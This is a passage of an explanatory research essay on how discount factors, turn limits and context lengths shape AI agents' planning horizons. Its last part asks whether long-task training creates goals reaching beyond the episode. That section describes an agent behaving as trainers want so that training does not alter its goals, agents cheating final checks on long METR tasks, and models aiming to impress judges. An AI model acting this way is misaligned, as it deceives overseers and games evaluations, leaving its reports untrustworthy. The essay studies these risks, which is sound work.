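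Bonnet and colleagues tested two kinds of meta-gradient agent on a chain task where the first action can have effects much later. They started γ at 0.95, let it move between 0.9 and 1, and set γ′ to 1. Both kinds failed to raise γ and settled on a short-sighted policy. The researchers gave the agents the true value of each state under the current γ, so errors in learning those values could not have caused the failure.

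Adding a second critic that always uses γ′ corrected the bias. This critic shares most of its network with the first, so it needs little extra computation. With it, both kinds of agent raised γ and found the best policy. A more common remedy, recentring the scores to average zero, did not correct the direction in which γ moved.

They then trained agents on Snake, a game in which a snake must eat apples on a six-by-six grid without running into its own body. They started γ at 0.8, an effective horizon of five steps. This time γ rose with or without the second critic, and both agents eventually reached the maximum score. The second critic made γ rise faster and improved performance during training.

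The researchers chose starting values that were too low to make the bias easy to see. The bias should be weaker when γ starts close to γ′, because the critic's estimates are then nearly right. It should also be weaker when the method uses more actual rewards before relying on the critic's estimate. The chain experiment used one reward, while Xu and colleagues trained their Atari agents on sequences of 20 steps.

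An automatic tuner may therefore choose a low γ because the agent cannot learn from a longer horizon or because the tuner undervalues distant rewards. A developer can test for the second cause by restarting the tuner from a high γ. If γ then stays high and the agent scores better over the whole task, the low value was a mistake.

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) identifies two further errors in meta-gradients. One arises because random variation in the data makes the updated weights noisy, and the average result from noisy weights differs from the result at the average weights. The other comes from the way standard software estimates second derivatives. Both errors make a learned γ less reliable, though neither obviously favors short horizons.

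### OpenAI Five's lengthening horizon

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, is a well-known case of developers lengthening a horizon by hand. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they raised it from 60 seconds to 840 over ten months. Two teams of five play for about 45 minutes, and the agent acts every 0.133 seconds, or roughly 20,000 times per game. They measure the effective horizon in game time:

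H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ)

The table shows how much weight a victory at the end of a 45-minute game has at the start, for each horizon used. "Rerun" is a second agent, trained from scratch after the first was finished.

| Effective horizon | Discount factor γ | Where they used it | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | Start of OpenAI Five | practically 0 |
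| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | Start of Rerun | 0.0000003 |
| 360 seconds | 0.9996 | End of Rerun | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.9998 | End of OpenAI Five | 0.04 |

Even the longest horizon covered less than a third of a typical game. The agent could learn with shorter ones because its reward also included points for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources. Adding such rewards reduces the need for a high γ because it gives an agent feedback on its progress long before the game ends.

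Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons made it win more often against its earlier self, up to the longest they tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. They used an already skilled agent because they did not expect beginners to plan far ahead. The result fits the prediction that the best γ rises with competence, but they did not repeat the comparison on a beginner.

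Rerun's results suggest that the last increase, from 360 to 840 seconds, mattered little. The team raised Rerun's horizon from 180 to 360 seconds after about 20 days and planned to raise it to 840 later. Before reaching 840, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it had used about a fifth as much computing power for its updates. Berner and colleagues conclude that the last increase was "ultimately not important", though they also expected Rerun to keep improving as they lengthened its horizon.

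Rerun also trained on the final version of the game from the start, while the team had changed the original agent's network and environment more than twenty times. The comparison therefore shows that an agent could do without the longest horizon, but not how much that horizon helped.

Here, a group of engineers acted as the outer loop. They changed settings when improvement levelled off, keeping some changes and reversing others. They lacked the resources to test each option in a separate training run, and they do not claim that their final settings were the best.

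OpenAI wrote that before the project, researchers, including its own, had generally believed long horizons would require fundamentally new methods. In the training run it described, γ was raised from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the half-life of a reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. The company concluded that existing algorithms could handle such horizons if they ran at sufficient scale and explored reasonably well. This supports the argument that the longest learnable horizon grows with computing power.

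The reward horizon depends little on some other settings that involve time. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the final γ as 1 − 1/6300, an effective horizon of 6,300 steps. Yet training traced errors back through the network's memory for only 16 steps, or about two seconds of play.

### Choosing a discount factor for each game

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020), the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, chooses among discount factors as it trains. It learns 32 policies, each with its own γ between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own weight on an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

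At the start of each episode, a controller picks one of the 32 policies using a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. The controller averages each policy's scores over recent episodes, adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the policy with the highest total. It ignores older episodes because the best choice can change as the agent learns. During training, it also picks at random half the time so that it keeps gathering information about every policy.

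The controller evaluates each policy by its undiscounted game score, so nobody has to pick a reference γ′. If tuning favoured long horizons regardless of the game, the controller should have moved the discount factor toward 0.9999 on every game.

On Skiing, the controller chose a high discount factor (γ) soon after the agent began to learn. The player in this game races downhill through gates and receives the whole reward at the end, with a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so an early mistake doesn't affect the reward until the run ends. On Hero, the controller generally chose a low γ throughout training. On Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, it started with low values and moved to higher ones as the agent improved.

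These four games fit the prediction that γ rises with competence, but Badia and colleagues paired high discount factors with little exploration and low ones with a lot. The controller may therefore have moved to a higher γ partly because a skilled agent needs less exploration. The same pairing may explain the controller's preference on Hero.

They also added the controller to R2D2, an agent without the exploration reward, so that its policies differed only in γ. The number of games on which R2D2 beat the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54, and its median score rose from 1,458% of the human level to 2,358%. Exploration rewards can't explain these gains, though learning several policies together may explain some of them.

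Fixing γ at 0.9999 let R2D2 beat the human benchmark on Skiing, but across the full set of games it made training very unstable and damaged final performance. A developer tuning a single value for all 57 games would therefore reject the horizon that Skiing needs.

That horizon also required a lot of training. Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion to pass it on Skiing. Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high γ, which makes returns vary more from one episode to the next and so requires more data. With fewer frames, the same controller could have made a long horizon look useless. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a later, more efficient agent built on Agent57.

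### Learned update rules

Researchers have also begun to automate the design of the whole learning algorithm, which normally includes γ. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual discounted return with a neural network that takes in a stretch of experience and produces the target the agent learns from. An outer loop adjusts the network according to how well the agent then performs.

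They tested this method, FRODO, on a simple game in which a paddle must catch a falling pellet. The agent gets 1 point for a catch and loses 1 for a miss, and receives no reward before the pellet lands. The inner loop used only three steps at a time, but the outer loop scored the complete game. FRODO learned to play perfectly, which no agent that looks only three steps ahead could do. It had learned to use predictions about what would happen after those three steps.

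This result supports the view that tuning lengthens horizons, at least up to the evaluation horizon. The segments were too short to include most outcomes, but the outer loop still trained the agent to take them into account. However, the game is very small and its outcomes are easy to predict, so a longer horizon here is also consistent with the view based on learning. The researchers also chose the evaluation horizon themselves when they specified a standard return for the outer loop.

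*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* took a similar approach across a set of environments. Its method learns what an agent should predict and how the agent should use those predictions, including how to base one estimate on another.

The most prominent recent example is *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature*. They trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment, with one shared network that determined how all of them learned. They repeatedly adjusted this network to improve the agents' measured performance, first on the 57 Atari games and then with more varied environments added. The resulting learning rule also worked well for new agents in games that were not used to develop it, such as NetHack and Sokoban.

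DiscoRL agents make some predictions whose meaning no one specified in advance. When Oh and colleagues examined these predictions, they found information about events on "moderate time-scales", such as large rewards and how random the agent's own choices would soon become. Their summary does not give these time-scales in steps or as an equivalent γ. The finding is weak evidence that automated design selects medium planning horizons, because "moderate" could cover a wide range and the agents may also take the future into account in other ways.

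Learned rules make the horizon harder to inspect. A developer can read an ordinary agent's γ from its settings and calculate roughly how far ahead rewards count. With a learned rule, the effective horizon can depend on thousands of weights, so the developer has to measure it, for instance by finding the longest delay at which the agent will still give something up for a reward. Language-model agents present a different problem, because their developers often set γ to 1 and limit the horizon through turn limits and context lengths.

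## How far tuning stretches turn limits and context lengths in language-model agents

According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. The training horizon then extends to the end of the episode, when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of turns, time or context. Developers who want a longer or shorter horizon therefore usually change one of those limits.

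### Why γ can stay at 1

A task that never ends needs a γ below 1 to keep the return finite, but a language model's episodes always end. Most also carry a single reward at the end, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. If an episode of T turns earns a final reward R, the action on turn t has a return of

γ^(T−t) × R

At γ = 1, this is simply R for every action, however early it came.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as fast becoming the standard training method for these agents. GRPO makes several attempts at the same task and compares their final rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure scores about −0.6. Every action in an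 attempt receives that attempt's score, so the first action in a successful 75-turn attempt gets as much credit as the last.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discounting would help. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps in which automated checks determine whether a task is complete. The ProCredit method reruns those checks after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the share that pass, much as OpenAI Five earned points for intermediate achievements. The researchers trained three sizes of model with ProCredit and with another method, GiGPO, at two discount factors. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

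| Model size, in parameters | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

A discount factor (γ) of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 turns. This setting hurt ProCredit at every model size, and the drop grew from 3 percentage points for the smallest model to more than 13 for the largest.

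Ma and colleagues explain the loss as a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, the first action receives 63% of the final reward in a successful 10-turn run but 23% in a successful 30-turn run. When several attempts at the same task succeed, the shortest nearly always gets the most credit, so the agent learns to take fewer turns. With discounting, ProCredit's runs were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the smallest model and 20% shorter for the middle one. The losses occurred mainly on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

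The longest horizons lowered scores in Xu and colleagues' Atari sweep, but language-model agents usually have episodes of tens of turns instead of thousands of steps. Methods such as GRPO also avoid the chain of estimates that hampered Park's robots. The ProCredit comparison covers only two discount factors, and the discounted runs had a standard deviation of 7 points at the largest size. Still, on this evidence, developers who care only about completing tasks have little reason to shorten the horizon through γ.

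### Discounting to save time

Developers who care about speed or cost sometimes discount future rewards on purpose. In a test reported in *GEM* (2025), a small model had to guess a number from 1 to 50 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. The best strategy halves the remaining range each time and takes about 5.6 guesses. Lower discount factors pushed agents toward that strategy. *GEM* adds that this incentive isn't compatible with GRPO, and that earlier researchers who used GRPO tuned the maximum number of turns to get efficient behaviour. In GRPO training, then, the turn limit partly substitutes for the discount factor.

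The Chinese company Moonshot AI discounted rewards when it trained its research agent in 2025. According to *Kimi Researcher*, the company's account of the method, step i of a correct run of T steps receives a reward of r × γ^(T−i), where r is the reward for the outcome and γ is a discount factor below 1. If two runs both reach the right answer, the early actions of the shorter one earn more. The company applied the discount only to correct runs, so it gave the agent no direct reason to fail quickly.

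Discounting can also shorten the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounting cut the average response on a set of school maths problems by 22% for one model and 13% for another, without significantly changing accuracy. Stronger discounting reduced accuracy. The researchers tried several discount factors, discarded any that lowered accuracy in training, and kept the one that produced the shortest responses. An outer loop that favours short responses in this way will choose a shorter horizon even when a longer one does no harm.

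*Learning to Explore* (2026) describes agents whose γ controls how much reward they get for gathering information. The agents took more steps as γ rose from 0.5 to 1, and near 1 they explored far more than necessary. The researchers chose 0.9 after weighing performance against the cost of running the agents.

### Raising the turn limit in stages

Training algorithms usually treat a turn limit as termination rather than truncation, so a run that reaches the limit unfinished scores 0, even if two more turns would have completed the task.

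Several teams have found that a high turn limit works badly at the start of training. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. With a limit of 10 turns, reward rose quickly and then collapsed, while with a limit of 5, training was stable but reward soon levelled off. Xi and colleagues suggest that an agent without basic skills uses many of its turns on unproductive exploration, and that training then accidentally reinforces some of it.

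The ScalingInter-RL method starts training with a low turn limit and raises it at set points. In the search task, it ended with a higher reward than training with either fixed limit. Its improvements over ordinary training in the same framework were consistent but fairly small. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the score rose from 34.0 to 38.3 on search questions, from 22 to 26 on web tasks, from 89 to 91 in a crafting game and from 92.2 to 96.7 in a simple grid world.

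*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on agents that use websites. Its method has a model attempt many tasks, then trains it to imitate the successful runs. The step limit determines which runs can succeed, and so which ones the model imitates. The study compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30. The table gives success rates on two benchmarks.

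| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, an agent trained with a limit of 30 steps from the beginning soon drifted into aimless exploration and ended up worse than with no training. The agent with a fixed limit of 10 used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. With a growing limit, runs first became shorter, then lengthened once the limit rose, as the agent learned to go back and try another route. The growing limit didn't help on every site. On GitHub, the agent trained with it succeeded only 45.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the agent with the fixed limit of 10. This was partly because the growing-limit agent left the site to use a search engine when GitHub's own menus would have worked.

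Shen and colleagues also compared two rates of raising the step limit on a smaller test. Adding 10 steps per round of training gave 32.3% success, and adding one gave 29.5%. They suggest that early exposure to longer runs helps. But the slower schedule, starting from 10 steps, would have reached only 20 after ten rounds, so the faster schedule's higher final limit could also explain the difference.

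*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the longest staged turn limits described here to train an agent to research questions using both text and images. The agent was allowed 25 turns for the first 5 training steps, 50 for the next 10 and 75 for the last 10, and its performance kept improving as the limit rose. A run with 75 turns from the start did about as well as a 25-turn run early on, then got worse.

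The higher limits may explain only part of the improvement. In the main run, a stronger model also guided the agent for the first five steps. When progress later stalled, the researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint and encouraged more varied behaviour. The 75-turn run kept the stronger model's guidance for longer, and in another test, longer guidance was followed by falling scores even with a low turn limit.

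### Longer problems and longer working hours

A higher limit is useful only if the training tasks need it. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, made the tasks longer by chaining school maths problems. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet in the next problem, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter in the one after that. Only the final answer earns a reward. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five.

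Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved only 35.1%. After getting the first problem right, it got the second right about 42% of the time. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks need skills that a model doesn't learn from single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

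Their training results support this. More practice on single problems raised accuracy on two-problem chains to only 39.4%. Adding two-problem chains to the training raised it to 56.2%, and continuing up to five-problem chains raised it to 58.5%. Accuracy on five-problem chains rose from 3.6% to 9.8%.

Training only on chains of five brought no improvement on long chains, probably because the model almost never succeeded. If all chains of five were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain no success about 75% of the time, and methods like GRPO learn nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. For chains of two, only about 3% of groups would contain no success. Each stage of the curriculum makes success at the next length more common. After training on chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, up from 6.7% at the start. This also helps explain why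 a high turn limit is more useful after an agent has practised with a low one.

In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured their limits in hours. Their 106-billion-parameter agent reads an AI research paper and tries to reproduce its results in code, which can take more than 12 hours. The table shows the agent's score on PaperBench, a benchmark for this task, after each stage of training.

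| Stage | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of very long runs | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

The last of the three extensions brought the largest gain, so there was no sign of improvement levelling off at six hours. But each stage also added training, and Liu and colleagues do not report an agent trained for the same total time with the limit held at two hours, so some of the improvement might have come without longer runs.

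Imitation lengthened the agent's runs much more than reinforcement learning did. After the researchers trained the model on recorded runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, its average run grew from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9. The agent was already working for longer than any limit the researchers later set during reinforcement learning. Developers can make an agent work for longer by training it to copy a more persistent model, without first extending the span over which it learns from rewards.

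### Where extra turns stop helping

All these schedules end at a maximum that someone chose in advance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, tried to find the right maximum from the agent's performance. They first trained separate 7-billion-parameter agents with fixed limits between 10 and 80 turns. On AppWorld, success (counting the best of eight attempts) rose from about 17% with 10 turns to about 60% with 30, then stayed about the same up to 60 turns. On BFCL, a benchmark in which agents call software functions, success was roughly flat from 20 turns to 50. Raising the limit continued to increase the compute used by each run after success had levelled off.

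The researchers also state that both benchmarks stop every run at 50 steps. If that cap applied during the sweep, limits above 50 could not have had any effect, but the flat stretch between 30 and 50 turns on AppWorld would still be evidence of a ceiling.

They then built a controller, Elastic Horizon, that adjusts the turn limit during training. It records the lengths of the 100 most recent successful runs and finds their 90th percentile, the length within which 90% of them finished. It adds 10 turns of headroom to get a target, keeps the target between 5 and 50, and moves the current limit a tenth of the way toward it. If K is the current limit and B is the 90th percentile, then while the target is within those bounds,

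new limit = 0.9K + 0.1(B + 10)

rounded down to a whole number.

At training step 100 on AppWorld, the 90th percentile was 37.21 turns, so the target was 47.21. If the limit was then 50, the new limit would be 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 47.21 = 49.72, which rounds down to 49. The controller would keep lowering the limit after later steps if the agent's successful runs stayed well below it.

The headroom lets the limit rise above the length of runs the agent has already completed. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, the limit shrank to about 7 turns and the agent solved only 15% of AppWorld tasks. Even with headroom, growth is gradual. At a limit of 10 turns, no new success can take longer than 10, so the target can't exceed 20 and the limit rises by at most one turn per update. They use the 90th percentile instead of the maximum because one lucky success after long wandering would otherwise raise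 the limit for every task.

The controller brought the limit into the flat range whether it started at 10 turns or at 50. The schedules of Xi and Shen, which can only raise the limit, ended at 50 in both cases. The next table compares average success rates after training with each approach.

| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
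| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Steady increase, as in AgentGym-RL | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Increase in larger steps, as in Shen's work | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon also saved computing power. Midway through training the larger model on AppWorld, it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than the fixed limit of 50. Near the end, it used 11% fewer than the alternative that used the most. The smaller model reached 50% success with 28% fewer total tokens than it needed under the fixed limit.

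The evidence for a ceiling is stronger than the evidence for this way of finding it. On AppWorld, the smaller model's lead over Shen's schedule was about 2 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. The larger models had only one run each. The comparison also left out a fixed limit of 30, which, judging by the sweep, would have done about as well as the controller.

The controller's final limit doesn't fully explain its success either. On AppWorld, the final limit was 28.1 turns with 10 turns of headroom and 28.7 with 15, yet success fell from 39.5% to 25.9%. Chance or the path the limit took during training must have mattered. The limit also didn't settle very firmly. With the standard settings, its standard deviation over the last 50 training steps was nearly 13 turns.

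The controller's turn limit can also reflect an agent's current ability rather than the length of the task. The controller learns only from successes, so if a group of tasks needs 45 turns and the agent never solves any of them, those tasks can't raise the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest using signs of partial progress, as ProCredit does, or setting a separate limit for each level of difficulty.

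Elastic Horizon puts into practice the view that tuning should settle on the horizon learning can support. It sets the horizon from the length of runs that already succeed, whereas a meta-gradient method adjusts it according to whether a longer one would improve the score. The researchers did use scores to compare percentiles and amounts of headroom, and found that larger values were not always better. Using the longest successful run instead of the 90th percentile pushed the limit to its maximum of 50 and lowered the success rate from 39.5% to 36%.

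### When a task outgrows the context

Context length limits how much an agent can remember, not which rewards count. Every turn adds text to the context, so a higher turn limit leaves less room for each turn if the context length stays the same. Tang and colleagues tripled the turn limit but kept the context at 128,000 tokens. An agent that used all 25 turns in the first stage would have had about 5,100 tokens per turn, including its reasoning and any web pages and images it retrieved. With 75 turns, it would have had about 1,700. If developers keep raising the turn limit without lengthening the context, agents will eventually run out of context before they run out of turns.

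For a reasoning model that uses no tools, the cap on response length serves as both the turn limit and the context limit, since the whole episode is one response. Developers adjust the cap to the problems. *Learning to Reason Efficiently* sets it at 786 tokens for school maths problems and 2,048 or 4,096 for two harder sets. Some developers also raise the cap in stages during training, for much the same reason that others raise turn limits.

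Agents can work on tasks that outgrow their context if only selected parts of the history are kept. Shen and colleagues showed their web agent only its three most recent page views and a list of all its past actions, so the context didn't have to hold 30 web pages in a 30-step run. Liu and colleagues divided very long runs into overlapping pieces, each short enough to fit in the context. Every piece began with the task and the agent's reading of the research paper, followed by a stretch of more recent work. This let them train on runs of hundreds of turns that were too long to fit in the context whole.

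Another approach is compaction, in which the agent or the software around it replaces older material with a shorter version. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained research agents on compressed context, then ran them with the full context. The agents performed nearly as well as others trained on full 128,000-token runs, and training was about twice as fast. An agent may therefore be able to handle more context than it was trained on.

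Laboratories have also divided long tasks among several agents. In *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, Schmid describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which can split a job among sub-agents that each have a separate context. This system scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, while a single agent scored 60.6%. Schmid notes that the system avoids the context overflow that affects long runs by one agent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding overflow, because several agents working in parallel can also do more research.

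Whether compaction lengthens the training horizon depends on how the developer assigns rewards. Suppose an agent works through three contexts and writes a summary at the end of each of the first two. If the final result counts toward all three, training rewards summaries that help with later work. If the developer scores each context only on its own results, the agent gains nothing from writing good summaries. An agent trained either way could work on the same task for a week, but only the first would have learned from consequences beyond its current context.

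### What sets the stopping point

Tuning in these experiments favored longer limits, but it raised them in stages and only up to a point that varied with the task. Halfway through training, 90% of successful runs finished within about 37 turns on AppWorld and 24 on BFCL, and extra turns stopped helping at a lower limit on BFCL than on AppWorld. The agents that reproduced research papers kept improving with limits of several hours. A small model's plateau at 30 turns on simulated phone apps is therefore weak evidence of where a larger model would level off on a week-long software project.

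An agent's competence matters as well as the task, and Du and colleagues found a fairly direct way to measure it. They took successful runs of household tasks in a text-based simulator and started their agent near the end of each run. Once it could reliably finish from there, they moved the starting point back. By the third checkpoint they plotted, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time with about 60% of the steps still to go. It could finish from further back as training went on, as the learning-based view predicts. Their full method solved 90% of the tasks with a small model, while GRPO solved 73%. The method requires a successful run of each task, which developers may not have for tasks that no one has completed.

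The time and money that training takes can stop developers before either of these limits does. In the Long-MDR experiment, collecting the runs for one training step took an average of 14.8 minutes under the 25-turn limit and 25.3 minutes afterwards, peaking at 36. Liu and colleagues considered full runs of more than 12 hours infeasible for reinforcement learning, so they used limits of two to six hours. If computing becomes cheaper or agents work faster, developers can use longer limits even if nothing else changes.

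All three constraints seem likely to loosen, because customers have reason to give agents longer jobs as the agents become able to finish them, and better agents make better use of extra turns. This fits the view that tuning lengthens horizons, but the experiments don't show an outer loop arriving at longer horizons on its own. In most of them, researchers decided to lengthen the limit and then checked whether the agent improved.

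An agent also may not use all the turns a longer limit allows. As Tang and colleagues raised their turn limit from 25 to 75, average tool calls rose only from 14.3 to 21.7, and incorrect runs used more calls than correct ones throughout. Shen and colleagues found that an agent trained with a limit of 5 steps often stopped too early when they later allowed it 30. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent stopped improving at 100 tool calls and did not use any additional calls it was allowed.

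An average run length can hide the runs that need a higher turn limit. The Long-MDR agent scored 35.7% on a visual browsing benchmark with 50 turns and 42.3% in a validation test with 75, although its average run in training was far shorter than either limit. If the two tests were otherwise alike, a minority of long runs accounted for much of the gain. To learn how far a turn limit has stretched an agent's behaviour, a developer would need to look at the full range of run lengths and at whether the agent uses early turns to prepare for much later ones, since an agent can take 75 turns while planning only one click ahead.

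## Whether training on longer tasks produces longer-range goals

An agent can carry out a week-long task without having any goals that extend past the week. Two agents might each spend a week moving a company's records to a new database. Both make backups on Monday that they will need on Thursday, and both finish on time. One aims only to get the job accepted on Friday, while the other also aims for the database to run well next year. Their work could be identical until something that would help next year requires a sacrifice this week.

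Longer turn limits train the planning skill that both agents have. The dispute is over whether they also make an agent more likely to care about what happens next year.

The difference matters because training changes an agent's weights after an episode ends. *Non-myopia stories* points out that an agent with a beyond-episode goal has a reason to influence that change. It could behave as its trainers want so that training doesn't change its goals, or avoid trying something it expects training to reinforce. An agent whose goals end with the episode has no such reason, however long the episode lasts.

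### What the time horizon measures

The best-known figures on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

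p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes a May 2026 METR report, which estimated that the best public models complete 50% of tasks that are about 12 hours long, but reach 80% only on tasks of 1.5 hours. Those figures imply that b is two thirds. On the same curve, the models would complete about 39% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks.

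The horizon has grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months.

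The trend is more certain than any single figure. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had expanded its task set to 228 in January, but only 31 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and most human times in the November set are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

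Performance on everyday work seems to lag well behind estimates based on METR's measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares those estimates with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. METR's trend best fits tasks that a program can check, but the November update also tried tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

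A one-week time horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. METR uses "long task" to mean one where each step depends on earlier ones, such as debugging a system in which every fix exposes a new fault. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

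The two database agents score the same on this measure, since both complete the job. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it concentrated on difficult long tasks and did not try to assess the model's alignment. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. This is slight evidence about aims, because an agent that cheats to pass the final check after hours of work seems to care more about the check than about whether the work will last.

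### Arguments that long training spills over

*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways an agent could acquire goals that extend beyond the episode, including four that need no outer loop. These four rely on the simplicity of unlimited goals, rewards that include forecasts, imitation of people, and the reward an agent can earn by protecting its goals from training. All four are plausible, but most would work about as well with short episodes as with long ones.

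According to the argument from simplicity, a network can represent "collect stamps" more easily than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" because the first goal has no time limit. Training often favours the simpler of two goals that earn the same reward. For example, a model might learn to be obedient instead of learning separately to write poems and answer questions on request.

A time limit may not add much complexity, though. Picking one stopping point out of 1,024 steps takes 10 bits, and picking one out of 65,536 takes 16. Making episodes 64 times longer therefore adds only 6 bits, which is tiny for a network with billions of weights. Many goals also have a natural end, so they don't need a time limit. An agent that wants to fix a bug, for example, can stop when the bug is fixed.

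Training on longer tasks could also lead to long-range goals indirectly. An agent that answers single questions may get by on learned reactions, without anything worth calling a goal, but an agent that works on a project for a week does better if it keeps the same aim through setbacks and changes of method. Training on long tasks might therefore create goals, and those goals might have no time limit. This is the strongest link between task length and long-range goals, but it is still speculative.

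The argument from forecasts starts with rewards that already depend on predictions about the distant future, as does Ngo's objection to myopic training. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that adds one feature to a program in each episode. A human judge scores each feature partly by guessing how many new users it will attract. The AI learns to predict user numbers because that helps it choose features the judge will like, and it may come to pursue user growth for its own sake.

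A model rewarded for likely profit, as in Carlsmith's example, might aim to impress the judge instead of making a profit. If the judge always overrates flashy features, training rewards an AI that builds them more than one that cares about users. Longer episodes could also weaken this argument. Developers use forecasts because they can't wait for results, so an episode long enough to include the results reduces the need for forecasts.

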